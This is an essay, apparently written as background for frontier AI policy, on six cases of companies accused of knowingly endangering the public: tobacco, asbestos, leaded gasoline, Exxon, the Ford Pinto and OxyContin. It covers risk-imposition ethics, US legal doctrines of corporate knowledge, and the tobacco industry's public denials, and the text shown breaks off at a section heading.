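# Corporations that knowingly endangered the public, and what their cases teach about frontier AI

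## The six cases and the terms needed to judge them

Over the past seventy years, courts, historians and journalists in the United States have accused a series of companies of knowingly exposing the public to danger. Six cases come up often: cigarettes, asbestos, leaded gasoline, Exxon and climate change, the Ford Pinto, and the painkiller OxyContin. Writers on AI now cite several of them as warnings about the companies that build the most capable AI systems.

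*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) gives the usual account of tobacco, the Pinto and OxyContin, in which a company starts with good intentions, learns that its product does harm and decides to carry on. This pattern fits parts of the record well, but it groups together cases that differ in who got hurt, what those people could have done about it and how much outsiders knew. The Pinto example, in which Ford calculates that lawsuits will cost less than a recall, also rests on a disputed reading of one document.

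### The cases in brief

Tobacco kills more than 7 million people a year, including over 1.6 million non-smokers, according to the World Health Organization's fact sheet *Tobacco and nicotine*. In *United States of America v. Philip Morris USA Inc* (2009), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld a finding that the main US cigarette makers had deceived the public for decades about disease and addiction. The companies had already settled with the states in 1998. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of that settlement at $200 to $240 billion over 25 years.

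Asbestos is a heat-resistant mineral fibre that manufacturers put into insulation, brakes and building materials for much of the twentieth century. It scars the lungs and causes cancer, often decades after a person breathes it in. Most of the harm fell on workers, Kipen (2004) notes in a review of *An Air that Kills*, though some people who had never worked with asbestos also fell ill. Claims from the injured drove Johns-Manville, the largest US producer, into bankruptcy in 1982.

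Leaded gasoline, which went on sale in 1923, contained tetraethyl lead, an additive that stopped engines from knocking. Within two years, some workers who made the additive had died of lead poisoning. Cars spread lead through the air for decades, with the worst effects on children's brains, until the United States finished phasing out leaded gasoline for road vehicles in 1996.

Exxon's scientists studied carbon dioxide from the late 1970s and forecast that burning fossil fuels would warm the planet. The company later publicly stressed the uncertainty of climate science. States and cities have sued it for deception, but most of their claims remain allegations because few of the suits have come to trial.

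The Pinto was a small car that Ford sold in the 1970s. Its fuel tank sat behind the rear axle, where a rear-end collision could rupture it and start a fire. Ford recalled about 1.5 million vehicles in 1978. A California jury awarded damages against the company that year, and an Indiana jury acquitted it of reckless homicide in 1980.

Purdue Pharma launched OxyContin, a strong opioid, in 1996 (Mulvihill, 2026, *OxyContin maker Purdue Pharma's settlement, by the numbers*). The company twice pleaded guilty to federal charges over its marketing (NTD, *Purdue Pharma Dissolves in Bankruptcy, Names Board of Nonprofit Successor*) and filed for bankruptcy in 2019. A $7.4 billion settlement with Purdue and its owners, the Sackler family, took effect on 1 May 2026 (California Attorney General, 2026, *Attorney General Bonta Announces $7.4 Billion Purdue Pharma and Sackler Family Opioid Settlement*).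 The opioid epidemic as a whole, which involves far more than Purdue's pills, has been linked to more than 900,000 US deaths since 1999 (Mulvihill, 2026, *OxyContin maker Purdue Pharma set to dissolve*).

| Case | Who faced the danger | Could they refuse? | How certain was the harm? | What outsiders knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco | Customers, and bystanders who breathed the smoke | Partly: addiction made quitting hard, and bystanders had little say | Very high over a lifetime of smoking | The lung cancer link from the early 1950s; much less about nicotine control and low-tar brands |
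| Asbestos | Mainly workers; also families and neighbours | Rarely: few workers had a full warning or another job to go to | High after heavy exposure, with a delay of decades | Lung scarring by the 1930s; the cancer link later |
| Leaded gasoline | Plant workers, then everyone | No, for anyone who breathed street air | Certain at high doses; slow to prove at everyday doses | That lead is a poison; little about low doses until the 1960s |
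| Exxon | Everyone, including people not yet born | No | Warming likely; its size and timing uncertain | A great deal: university and government scientists published similar forecasts |
| Ford Pinto | Drivers and passengers | They could buy another car, but had no particular reason to | Very low for any one car; near certain that some would burn | Little about this fuel tank until the late 1970s |
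| OxyContin | Patients, and people who got hold of diverted pills | Partly: patients relied on their doctors, and some became addicted | Uncertain for one patient; near certain across millions of prescriptions | That opioids are addictive; less about the basis for Purdue's sales claims |

These entries are rough, and several changed over the years. Smoking is the clearest example of near-certain harm. Tobacco kills up to half of the users who do not quit, according to WHO's *FCTC 2030*. The last column needs care because a company can influence what outsiders know. *Ongoing downplaying of the carcinogenicity of chrysotile asbestos by vested interests* describes how the asbestos industry influenced scientific findings and so delayed knowledge of the link between asbestos and cancer. Ignorance among doctors and regulators may then be part of the charge against a company, so it would be odd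 to count it as an excuse.

### Hazard, risk and consent

A hazard is something that can cause harm, such as a drum of flammable solvent in a workshop. A risk is the chance of that harm combined with its severity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) illustrates the difference with two ways of making such a workshop safer. Replacing the solvent with something that does not burn removes the hazard. Fire extinguishers or a ban on open flames lower the risk but leave the hazard in place, so an unforeseen chain of events can still start a fire. In the leaded gasoline case, better ventilation in the plants could protect the workers who blended the additive, but only taking the lead out of the fuel could protect people in the street.

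Risk analysts often measure a risk by multiplying the probability of a harm by its severity. If the harm is death, the result is the expected number of deaths. This number is useful, but it leaves out who bears the risk. Suppose one plan exposes a single person to a 90% chance of death, and another exposes each of a hundred people to a 1% chance. The expected deaths are 0.9 and 1.0, so the first plan scores better, even though it almost certainly kills a particular person. Many people would choose to spread the danger instead, and the encyclopedia treats that preference as reasonable.

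Risk imposition means exposing people to a chance of harm that they have not accepted, whether or not the harm occurs. For example, a factory that vents fumes over a town imposes a risk on the residents. Shrader-Frechette (1998), in *Risk*, observes that the dangers individuals run in private life, such as eating a fatty diet, tend to be more voluntary than those that industrial plants create for a whole society.

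A person accepts a risk only if they know roughly what the danger is and have a tolerable way to avoid it. Low-tar cigarettes fail the first condition. Smokers who worried about their health bought them as a safer choice. According to the evidence before the D.C. Circuit, the manufacturers knew by the early 1970s that smokers made up for the missing nicotine by puffing more often, inhaling more deeply or covering the ventilation holes with their fingers, and so took in as much tar as before. Those smokers had accepted a smaller risk than the one they faced. Secondhand smoke and leaded exhaust fail the second condition, because even fully informed people have to breathe the air around them.

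Companies have often argued in court that the public did accept the danger. *Everyone knew but no one had proof* (2006) examines how the tobacco industry used historians as expert witnesses to support two claims. The first was that people had always known cigarettes were harmful, so smokers had themselves to blame. The second was that honest doubt persisted among doctors long after the 1950s, so the industry had acted responsibly in saying there was no proof. These claims are hard to reconcile, because if the evidence left experts in real doubt, ordinary smokers can hardly have known enough to consent.

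### Why some risk imposition is allowed

Each car trip creates a small chance of killing a pedestrian, usually for a minor errand, and nobody asks the pedestrian first. A moral rule against every such act would prohibit most of ordinary life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point about a rule requiring everyone's consent, which would let any resident veto every car in town.

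There has to be a line between permissible and impermissible risks, but philosophers have had trouble drawing it. The size of the risk clearly matters. Burri (2022), in *Conceptualising morally permissible risk imposition without quantified individual risks*, discusses an example from James Lenman. One man takes a country drive that carries a one-in-a-million risk of death for the locals. Another sets off small explosions in his kitchen, with a one-in-ten risk of death for his neighbours. Both enjoy themselves about equally, and both are as careful as they can be. Lenman thinks only the driver acts permissibly, largely because the risk is so much lower. Taking care is evidently not enough if the activity stays very dangerous however carefully one does it.

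Whether a risk is acceptable also depends on fairness. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposes treating acceptable risk as an exchange. I may endanger you a little by driving because you may do the same to me, and we both benefit from cars. More generally, exposing someone to a risk can be acceptable when it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Ordinary driving meets this standard fairly well. The exchange is much less fair to an asbestos worker who gets no warning and little of the profits, and people born in 2100 cannot impose any risk on Exxon in return.

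Burri doubts that exact odds can support as much of the argument as Lenman's example suggests. Suppose a country's dog owners walk their dogs for 365 million hours a year and have 365 serious accidents. The average risk is one in a million per hour, but an owner has no good way to work out the risk of walking *this* dog on *this* street. The problem seems less severe for a large manufacturer. A firm that sells a million copies of one car is deciding about the average risk, which it can estimate from crash tests and accident reports, so it cannot as easily claim that it had no way to know it.

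A company can therefore know of a risk without having done wrong. Every carmaker knows that people will die in its cars, and every drug company knows that some patients will react badly. The charge of knowingly endangering the public becomes serious when the danger was too great for the benefit, the company failed to take a reasonable precaution, or it hid its findings from the people at risk. The charge also depends on what it can mean for an organisation of thousands of people to "know" something.

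### What the law can do about it

A civil case is a claim by one party against another, and a successful one normally ends in an order to pay money, to do something or to stop doing something. Both injured people and governments can bring civil cases. The claimant usually has to show only that the claim is more likely true than not. In a criminal case, the government prosecutes, must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and can ask for a fine or prison. A court can convict a corporation of a crime but cannot imprison it.

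The US government's racketeering case against the tobacco companies was civil, although "racketeering" sounds criminal. The government won orders restricting the companies' future conduct, but the D.C. Circuit ruled that it could not use this kind of suit to make them hand over past profits. In Purdue's criminal case, a federal judge imposed a $3.544 billion fine and a further $2 billion in forfeiture in April 2026, according to the Department of Justice's *Opioid Manufacturer Purdue Pharma Sentenced for Fraud and Kickback Conspiracies*. The federal government will collect $225 million of this under a negotiated deal, Mulvihill reports, and prosecutors charged no individual employee or owner.

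Civil and criminal law also treat luck differently. In *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, Rowe imagines a drunk driver who narrowly misses a pedestrian without him noticing. On a number of plausible views, she has wronged him. The state can prosecute her for driving drunk, but an ordinary claim for damages would fail because he has no injury to be compensated for. Civil law mostly treats a company the same way if it takes an outrageous risk with other people's lives and happens to injure no one.

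Ordinary damages compensate the victim for a loss. Punitive damages are an additional sum meant to punish the wrongdoer and deter others, and US courts reserve them for conduct worse than carelessness, such as fraud or a conscious disregard for safety. One argument for them is that compensation alone charges a company too little when some victims never sue. Suppose a product does $10 million of harm to each of five people, and only one of them sues. Compensation would cost the company $10 million for $50 million of harm, and the product might still be profitable. Punitive damages of $40 million would cover the rest. Critics reply that juries set these sums unpredictably, and that the money goes to whoever happened to sue.

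Claimants can rarely prove any of this without a company's internal documents. They depend on discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side can be made to hand over such documents, but discovery does not always produce much. People began suing cigarette makers in 1954, and that decade's lawsuits uncovered almost no company documents. When the federal government's case went to trial fifty years later, the court received nearly 14,000 exhibits.

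### Where the evidence comes from

Most of what anyone knows about these companies' private thinking comes from such lawsuits. *Who Has Used Internal Company Documents for Biomedical and Public Health Research* (Wieland, Rutkow and colleagues, 2014) found 361 health studies based on internal company documents. Litigation had supplied the documents for 97% of the studies, and 90% of the studies concerned tobacco. For the chemical industry, *Unveiling chemical industry secrets* (Dong and Gagnon, 2025) found 18 studies that met its criteria, four of them about asbestos. Fifteen of the 18 used court documents, and seven used leaks. The historians Gerald Markowitz and David Rosner, who have written about the lead industry, also worked from documents they received through litigation, according to *Combining Social Science and Environmental Health Research for Community Engagement*.

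Litigation can make an enormous number of company documents public. *Tobacco industry issues management organizations* counts over 47 million pages of released tobacco documents, and Purdue and the Sacklers must publish more than 30 million documents under their settlement, according to the California Attorney General. But a huge archive can still be skewed. Companies that nobody sued are missing, and *Transnational Tobacco Company Interests in Smokeless Tobacco in Europe* had no such papers for Imperial Tobacco, JTI or Swedish Match. Coverage also varies within a single corporate group. British American Tobacco's Chinese subsidiary was not a defendant, which limited the documents available for *“Efforts to Reprioritise the Agenda” in China*. Defendants can also withhold papers by claiming legal privilege, as *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration-Commissioned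 Institute of Medicine Report* notes, and tobacco companies destroyed some of theirs.

Those gaps probably make the companies look better than they were, but other pressures work the opposite way. A claimant's lawyers search the files for the most damaging memo, which may record one worried engineer's opinion rather than the decision-makers' view, and later readers know what harm followed. The largest gap is the lack of files from companies that found a hazard early and quietly dropped the product. They gave people little reason to sue, so their files stayed closed. Without those files, we can't tell from these six cases how often a company that discovers a danger continues anyway.

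## When a corporation counts as knowing that it endangers people

Whether a company knew of a danger depends on how sure a person must be before awareness counts as knowledge, and on whose awareness counts as the company's. US courts have answered both questions, but some of their most important answers came from cases that had nothing to do with dangerous products, such as one about a patent on a deep fryer and another about a bank that failed to file its paperwork.

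### Four states of mind

Many US states took the vocabulary of their criminal law from the *Model Penal Code*, a template published in 1962 by the American Law Institute, an association of judges, lawyers and law professors. The code ranks four states of mind from most to least blameworthy: purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence.

Suppose a company sells an electric heater with a safety switch meant to cut the power if the heater overheats. The switch sticks, the heater starts a fire and a customer dies. The manager in charge acted purposely if he wanted that death, for example if he jammed the switch and sent the heater to a rival. He acted knowingly if he did not want anyone to die but was aware that a death was practically certain, as he would be if he sold a bedridden man a heater that he knew always caught fire. He acted recklessly if his engineers had told him that one switch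 in fifty sticks, and he understood the danger but shipped the heaters anyway to meet the Christmas orders. He was negligent if he never thought about the switches, although any competent manufacturer would have tested them.

Knowledge and recklessness differ mainly in how likely the person thinks the harm is, but recklessness also requires that the risk be unjustifiable as well as substantial. A surgeon whose operation kills one patient in five is not reckless if the patients would die without it. Lawyers disagree about whether "substantial" is a separate requirement or whether a smaller risk can qualify when there is no good reason for taking it. If it is a separate requirement, a company whose mass-market product exposes each customer to a one-in-a-million danger for no good reason might never count as reckless, however many customers it has.

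The code also distinguishes knowing a fact from knowing a result. The manager who has read the test reports knows that some switches stick, but he may be only reckless about deaths if he thinks a fire is possible and hopes it won't happen. Public accusations that a company "knew" often blur this difference. A laboratory report that a product contains a poison proves that someone knew about the poison, without proving that anyone was practically certain people would die of it.

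### Whose knowledge counts

A corporation has no mind of its own, so courts attribute to it what its employees know and intend when acting within the scope of their jobs. A corporation can therefore be guilty even of an offence that requires intent. The D.C. Circuit, in its 2009 tobacco decision, traced this rule to a 1909 Supreme Court case about a railroad. Under the rule, the heater company knows that its switches stick if one of its testers finds this out, but not automatically if its accountant hears it from a neighbour at a party.

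The tester's rank makes no difference under the usual federal rule. This makes knowledge easy to attribute, perhaps too easy. One junior employee's finding can become the knowledge of a firm with 100,000 staff, even if the report never left her desk. Some states ask for more in serious criminal cases and look at what senior managers authorised or recklessly tolerated. Even so, "the company knew" can be legally correct when nobody with the power to stop sales had any idea. (The reverse also happens: for some public-welfare offences, courts can convict an executive who knew nothing.)

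### Choosing not to find out

The attribution rule gives managers a reason to avoid bad news. If a company legally knows a test result as soon as the tester reads it, its safest legal course may be not to test. Courts respond with the doctrine of willful blindness, which treats some people who avoided the truth as if they had known it.

The leading modern statement on willful blindness comes from a dispute over a fryer with a "cool-touch" surface. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, bought a fryer made by SEB, copied everything except its cosmetic features, and asked a US patent attorney whether it was free to sell the result. It did not tell the attorney about the copying, according to Foley & Lardner's *Supreme Court Says Willful Blindness Can Satisfy Knowledge Requirement For Induced Infringment*. It is hard to see why a company would pay for a legal opinion and withhold the fact the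 attorney most needed, unless it wanted to be able to deny knowledge later.

SEB won in the U.S. Supreme Court, whose 2011 decision in *Global-Tech Appliances* (named after Pentalpha's parent company) set two requirements for willful blindness. The defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists, and must take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. The lower court had accepted a weaker standard, "deliberate indifference to a known risk". *A Summary of the Supreme Court's Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A* (Arner, 2011) explains that the justices held this did not satisfy the patent statute.

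Suppose a supplier tells the heater company's manager that a new batch of switches is almost certainly defective. If the manager cancels Monday's test and asks the laboratory to put nothing in writing, he is willfully blind. If the supplier had instead put the chance of a defect at one in ten, and the manager had shipped the heaters without testing, he would be reckless, because he knowingly took a risk but did not believe the defect was probable. If the supplier had given no warning, and the company had run the standard tests, which happen to miss this kind of fault, the company would have honestly failed to find out. It might be negligent if better tests were easy to run, or no one might be at fault.

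The Supreme Court equated willful blindness with knowledge partly on the moral ground that people who know enough to shield themselves from the proof are just as culpable as people who have seen it. Justice Kennedy disagreed, which the law firm Day Pitney notes was his only disagreement with his colleagues. His position is logical, because a manager who cancels a test does not know what it would have shown. But excusing the manager for that reason would reward the decision to cancel. The Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* (2011) describes the case as the first in which the Supreme Court held that willful blindness can substitute for actual knowledge. It suggests that the ruling, though made in a patent case, could set the standard for every federal crime that requires knowledge.

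The high-probability requirement leaves a gap for new hazards. A company that thinks there is a 30% chance its product causes cancer, and decides not to study the matter, does not meet the requirement, even though the study would have been the most likely way for its estimate to rise to 90%. The company may still be reckless, but it can avoid the charge of knowing as long as it doesn't do the research. Motive is also difficult to prove, because a budget can look the same whether managers cancelled a study to save money or because they feared what it would find.

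### Adding up what employees know

Willful blindness requires at least one person who suspects the truth, and in a large company there may be no such person. Suppose the heater company changes its switch supplier. A buyer knows that the new switch cuts the power at 130°C, while the old one cut it at 100°C. A chemist knows that the plastic casing starts to soften at 115°C. A complaints clerk knows that customers dry wet clothes over the heater, which traps the heat. Each fact looks harmless to the person who knows it, and the casing's softening point was harmless until the switch changed. Together, the facts mean that a heater under wet clothes can keep getting hotter until the casing sags onto the element and burns.

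The doctrine of collective knowledge attributes to a company the sum of what its employees know separately. Under this doctrine, the company may have known that its heater was a fire hazard.

The best-known case for this doctrine involved the Bank of New England. Federal law required banks to report any cash transaction above $10,000. On 31 occasions in 1983 and 1984, James McDonough went to a branch of the bank, handed a teller two to four cheques at once, each for less than $10,000, and received more than $10,000 in a single bundle of cash. The bank filed no reports of these withdrawals until May 1985, shortly after it received a grand jury subpoena.

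At trial the judge told the jurors to look at the bank as an institution, so that if employee A knew one part of the reporting rule, B another and C a third, the bank knew them all. The jury convicted the bank on 31 counts but acquitted McDonough, and also acquitted two former head tellers of helping the bank break the law. On appeal, in *United States v. Bank of New England*, Judge Bownes (1987) called the instruction "not only proper but necessary" for a bank with the divided structure common to large corporations. He reasoned that companies split a task into parts, so a company's knowledge of the task is the sum of what its employees know about those parts.

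A jury could have found that particular employees knew everything that mattered, without combining what different employees knew. A former teller testified that one of the head tellers knew the withdrawals were reportable and once chose not to file a report because McDonough was "a good customer". Staff speculated that he was a bookmaker. An internal memo of May 1983 had told branch managers and head tellers to report multiple transactions that together passed $10,000 in a day. The case therefore establishes that a court may aggregate employees' knowledge, but it is a poor test of what happens when no single employee knew all the relevant facts.

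The bank's employees were also supposed to know parts of a rule, which can simply be added together. But someone who had all three facts about the heater on one sheet of paper would still need some engineering sense to foresee the fire. Calling the combined facts "knowledge" assumes that somebody would have drawn the conclusion, and that assumption gets weaker as the conclusion requires more expertise.

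### Whether a guilty mind can be added up

The bank objected on appeal that the instruction let the jury convict it for negligently running a poor communications network. The objection is serious because the buyer, the chemist and the complaints clerk did nothing wrong, and it is not obvious how combining what three innocent people knew makes the company guilty. The heater company failed to bring the facts together, which sounds like negligence, the lowest of the four states of mind. Aggregation seems to raise that to knowledge, two levels higher, though nobody made a worse decision.

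Bownes's answer starts with how companies organise themselves. He quoted an earlier court's view that a corporation cannot plead innocence on the ground that no single employee had all the information. Without this rule, a firm could benefit from keeping its departments apart. In a family workshop making the same heaters, one woman might buy the switches, choose the plastic and answer the phone. She would have all three facts and might well see the danger. It would be strange if the heater company were in a better legal position than the workshop solely because it had more departments.

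That argument is strongest against a company that separates its departments on purpose, or that ignores warnings about its poor communications. It is much weaker as a reason to say that a company that was merely disorganized *knew* anything. Collective knowledge seems a reasonable basis for making the company compensate the people it injured, since they should not lose out because of how it handled its information, but punishing the company requires something more like fault.

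Courts will mostly add up what a corporation's employees knew, but they look for wrongful intent in specific people. In 2006, the trial judge in the government's racketeering case against the cigarette makers found that the companies had deceived the public. Fraud requires an intent to defraud, and in their *Response and Reply Brief for Defendants-Appellants*, the companies argued that the judge had wrongly inferred that intent from their collective knowledge. They said she had compared public statements with what the company as a whole knew, without identifying a dishonest employee.

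The D.C. Circuit said it was "dubious" of collective intent and cited decisions from other courts with similar doubts, including Bank of New England. But it did not rule on the theory, because it found that the trial judge had also applied the proper test, which depends on the state of mind of the officers and employees who made, ordered or approved the statement.

Direct evidence of what a chief executive was thinking is rare, so the court allowed an inference. If a company's research repeatedly shows that smoking is addictive, internal memos acknowledge it, and the chief executive then publicly says that smoking is not addictive, a court may infer that the executive meant to deceive, even if the executive may not have received the memos. The judges added that such widespread knowledge at least shows reckless disregard for whether the statement was true, which is enough for fraud. The trial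 judge also had some direct evidence. In 1971, Philip Morris's president denied on television that smoking endangered pregnant women or their babies, two years after his head of research had given him information to the contrary.

The inference resembles aggregation, since it also reasons from what many people knew to what one person must have known. It is stronger when the fact is central to the business. It is very hard to believe that the head of a cigarette company had no idea what the company's scientists thought about smoking and disease, but the head of an appliance maker with 400 products could easily never have heard of one plastic casing.

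RJR (2010) argued in a petition to the Supreme Court that there was no finding that any individual had said anything he or she believed to be false. The appeals court, however, had understood the trial judge to have concluded that chief executives and other senior officials made or approved statements they knew to be false or misleading. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2010, according to *United States v. Philip Morris USA, et al* in the legal database Tobacco Control Laws. This left the decision standing without endorsing its reasoning.

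Bank of New England offers another way to find fault in an organisation, which I think is better. Besides asking whether any employee had acted willfully, the trial judge let the jury consider whether the failure to report came from "flagrant organizational indifference". She told the jurors to consider the bank's efforts to teach its staff the law, its checks on whether they followed it, and its response when information came in. Jurors using this test don't have to treat what separate employees knew as if one person knew it all. They can ask whether the heater company had any system for passing complaints to its engineers, and what its managers did when they heard that the system was failing.

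### Knowing that someone will die

So far the heater company has been uncertain about a fault in its product. Sometimes a manufacturer understands the fault very well and is uncertain only about who will suffer. Take a carmaker with 2 million cars of one model on the road, each with a 1 in 500,000 chance per year of a failure that kills one person. The expected number of deaths is 2,000,000 × 1/500,000, or 4 a year. If the failures are independent, the chance that every car gets through the year safely is

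(1 − 1/500,000)^2,000,000 ≈ e^−4 ≈ 0.018.

The chance of at least one death is then about 98% in one year and above 99.9% over two. The company has statistical knowledge, meaning that it is nearly certain some people will die but cannot say which ones. Each car still has a 99.9998% chance of getting through the year without such a failure.

The Model Penal Code's definition, read literally, seems to cover this carmaker, because its managers are aware that selling the cars is practically certain to cause a death. The code treats a knowing killing as murder, but prosecutors do not use the definition that way. Even in the Pinto case, Indiana charged Ford with reckless homicide rather than murder.

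Kenneth Simons, a law professor, defends a version of this restraint in *Statistical Knowledge Deconstructed* (2012). One of his cases is a large construction project whose owner can predict from past accident figures that some workers will be hurt. In his view, knowing that an activity will harm someone is usually much less culpable than knowing that a particular act will harm a particular person. Near certainty depends on how many separate risks are added together. A small carmaker with 20,000 cars and the same fault would expect 0.04 deaths a year and have about a 4% chance of causing any. If near certainty were enough, the large firm would count as knowingly killing people and the small one would not, although every driver faced the same danger. The maker of a very safe product would also count as knowingly killing people once it had sold enough of them.

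If the heater manager sends ten heaters to one nursing home, aware that one of them will burn the building down tonight, he kills knowingly even though he can't name a single resident, so the victims' anonymity can't be the whole explanation. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of US injury law, would treat near certainty of harm as intent only when the likely victim is a particular person or belongs to a small group in a limited area. Nobody has said how small the group must be, but the rule distinguishes the nursing home case from the highway case.

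Someone who accepts Simons's view can still blame the carmaker severely. The carmaker had estimated the deaths, so it cannot claim that they were a surprise, and it can hardly avoid the question of whether its decision was justified. Suppose a $10 part would remove the fault. Fitting it to 2 million cars would cost $20 million and save about 40 lives if the cars stay on the road for ten years, which is $500,000 per life. A company that does this calculation and leaves the part out may well be reckless. Even then, the calculation itself is not the offence, and refusing to estimate deaths would not prevent any. The same applies to documents such as Ford's cost memo.

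### What moral knowledge requires

Courts use legal tests to decide whose awareness they may attribute to a company. These tests are useful for settling lawsuits but are sometimes a bad guide to blame. Legally, a number in a laboratory notebook can count as corporate knowledge, but moral knowledge also requires that somebody understood what the number meant for the people using the product. The chemist who wrote down 115°C knew something about plastic, but would have had moral knowledge only after realising what that temperature meant for house fires.

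That person also needs some power to act, or at least a way to reach those who have it. A tester who understands the danger and reports it to a manager has done most of what anyone could ask, and the blame then belongs mainly to the manager. If the report never arrives because the company punishes people who bring bad news, the managers who created that climate are responsible for their own ignorance. They did wrong when they taught their staff to keep quiet, perhaps years before the fault existed.

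A company can know, in the moral sense, that it endangers people without being practically certain that harm will follow. If it has good evidence of a grave danger, it should respond well before anyone could testify that the harm was sure to happen. It should also investigate further when no one else can, for example because outsiders have never seen the product's formula. In everyday speech, people say that a company "knew" when it had strong reasons to believe its product was dangerous and carried on regardless. The law usually calls this recklessness, which is a more accurate accusation and only slightly less serious.

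Companies also outlive the people who learn things on their behalf. A scientist may prove a hazard in 1965 and retire in 1980, and by 1995 the scientist's report may be in a warehouse that no current employee has visited. It would be unfair to call the managers in 1995 liars if they deny the hazard in good faith. But the company kept its patents, brand and customer lists all that time, and it could have kept the report where its managers would find it.

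## Denying a known hazard in public: the tobacco companies

Scientists at the big American cigarette makers reported the same dangers decade after decade, while the companies' executives and press officers kept telling the public that nobody had proved anything. Because the findings were repeated so often, the companies could seldom excuse a false denial as an honest mistake made after an old report was lost.

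### The evidence by 1954

The surgeons Alton Ochsner and Michael DeBakey linked smoking to lung cancer in a 1939 paper, according to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*. Stronger studies followed in 1950. In Britain, Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill compared 649 men with lung cancer to 649 men in hospital for other reasons. Only 2 of the cancer patients were non-smokers, against 27 of the others. An American study found a similar pattern that year.

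These researchers had asked people about their smoking after they fell ill, and sick people may misremember. Two later kinds of evidence did not have this weakness. In late 1953, Ernst Wynder and colleagues reported that they had painted cigarette tar on the backs of mice and that 44% developed skin cancer. In 1954, two teams that had first asked men about their smoking and then recorded who died found far more lung cancer deaths among the smokers. One team followed nearly 188,000 American men.

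An executive who read everything available in December 1953 would have had strong evidence that cigarettes cause lung cancer, but most scientists did not yet consider it proved. In *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc.* (2006), the government's racketeering case against the companies, Judge Gladys Kessler found that scientists did not reach a consensus until the US Surgeon General's report of 1964. The companies' early statements therefore deserve more leniency than their later ones.

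### The Plaza Hotel and the Frank Statement

On 15 December 1953, the heads of all but one of the major American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York. They feared for the industry's survival, according to PBS's *A Council of War*, and turned to the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton. A memo from that day records their demand for a campaign "entirely 'pro cigarette' in nature". In a second memo nine days later, the firm called the cancer link "a serious problem of public relations" and regretted that nothing could "stop people from being interested in their health".

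The companies also agreed not to advertise their cigarettes as less risky than a rival's, according to the D.C. Circuit's 2009 decision on the racketeering appeal, *USA v. Council for Tobacco Research, et al*. This mattered because competition can expose a hazard. A firm with a safer product normally has a strong reason to advertise that fact, which tells the public that the other products are dangerous.

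On 4 January 1954, the companies ran the Tobacco Industry Research Committee's *A Frank Statement To Cigarette Smokers* (1954) as a full-page advertisement in more than 400 newspapers. It said that the authorities did not agree on the cause of lung cancer and that there was "no proof" that smoking was one of the causes. The companies also said, "We believe the products we make are not injurious to health." They promised to treat people's health as a responsibility "paramount to every other consideration in our business" and to pay for research under a scientist of "unimpeachable integrity".

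The claim about proof was defensible in January 1954, but the statement of belief is harder to defend. *Philip Morris USA Inc. v. United States*, the Justice Department's 2010 brief to the Supreme Court, cites trial findings that the companies had by then "documented a large number of known carcinogens" in cigarette smoke. This shows that the men who signed the advertisement had a good reason to worry and kept it from their customers. It does not show that they knew their product killed people, because finding a carcinogen in smoke does not prove that smokers get cancer from it.

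At trial, the companies said they had made their pledges honestly and kept them. The research committee did fund research, but it also paid for "special projects" meant to produce favourable results and witnesses for lawsuits. The Justice Department notes that company lawyers directed some of the research and the industry cited the results as if disinterested scientists had produced them. The promise of independent research made this worse than ordinary lobbying, because it gave smokers a reason to wait for the committee's answer.

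### What the companies wrote and what they told the public

In 1961, Helmut Wakeham, Philip Morris's head of research, told the company in a memo that a "medically acceptable low-carcinogen cigarette" might be possible with time, money and "unfaltering determination". When the memo surfaced in court almost 27 years later, Philip Morris's lawyers argued that Wakeham had been writing about substances that cause cancer in animals, and had never said they did so in people. The journalist Richard Kluger, who wrote a history of the industry, asks why, in that case, Wakeham was urging the company to make such a large effort. The lawyers' reading is possible, but the phrase "medically acceptable" implies that Wakeham thought existing cigarettes were not.

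After 1964 the companies could no longer point to a divided medical profession, but they kept calling the harm of smoking an open question for another three decades. A 1969 Brown & Williamson marketing proposal contains the line "Doubt is our product" and describes doubt as the best way to compete with the facts already in the public's mind. Fred Panzer of the Tobacco Institute, the industry's public relations body, described the same approach in a May 1972 memo. He wrote that the industry's strategy for nearly twenty years had been "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it" (the memo is reproduced on SourceWatch, a wiki about corporate influence).

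Doubt had practical advantages over denial. Opponents can refute a denial, and a court can punish it, but a call for more research sounds responsible. Doubt was also sufficient, because smokers who want to continue do not have to believe that cigarettes are safe, only that it is reasonable to put off quitting. A senior Philip Morris executive wrote of giving smokers "a psychological crutch and a self-rationale to continue smoking".

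Panzer's description was too generous to the industry, which often denied things outright. The following examples come from the findings that the D.C. Circuit reviewed.

| Subject | Inside the industry | In public |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer | Reynolds scientists called the presence of carcinogens in cigarettes "now well established" | 28 years later, Reynolds advertised the link between smoking and disease as an "open controversy" |
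| Addiction | 1963: Brown & Williamson's general counsel wrote that the company sold "nicotine, an addictive drug" | 1982: the Tobacco Institute publicised testimony likening attachment to smoking to a liking for tennis, candy or hamburgers |
| Quitting | 1985: Philip Morris's top managers learned that most smokers wished they did not smoke | 1997: Philip Morris's chief executive compared cigarettes to Gummi Bears |
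| "Light" cigarettes | 1978: a British American Tobacco memo acknowledged that most habitual smokers make up for reduced nicotine and take in more tar as a result | For decades: companies promoted these brands to smokers worried about their health |
| Secondhand smoke | Consultants reported that the Tobacco Institute knew a 1981 study linking it to lung cancer was correct | The Institute claimed that the study contained a statistical error |

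The last row is the clearest evidence of lying. The companies argued on appeal that they had been free to dispute the dangers of secondhand smoke before 1986 because scientists had not yet reached a consensus. The judges replied that the question was what the companies themselves knew. Someone who makes up an error in a study he believes is correct is lying, even if half the profession honestly doubts the study.

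The evidence on addiction is nearly as strong, although the companies had a better argument there. Scientists had changed the definition of "addiction" over the years, and the companies claimed that they had kept to the older, narrower one. But some of their representatives also denied that nicotine caused *dependence*, which made the dispute over definitions irrelevant. *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction* quotes a Tobacco Institute memo warning that the industry could not defend smoking as "free choice" if the smoker was "addicted".

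### The racketeering case

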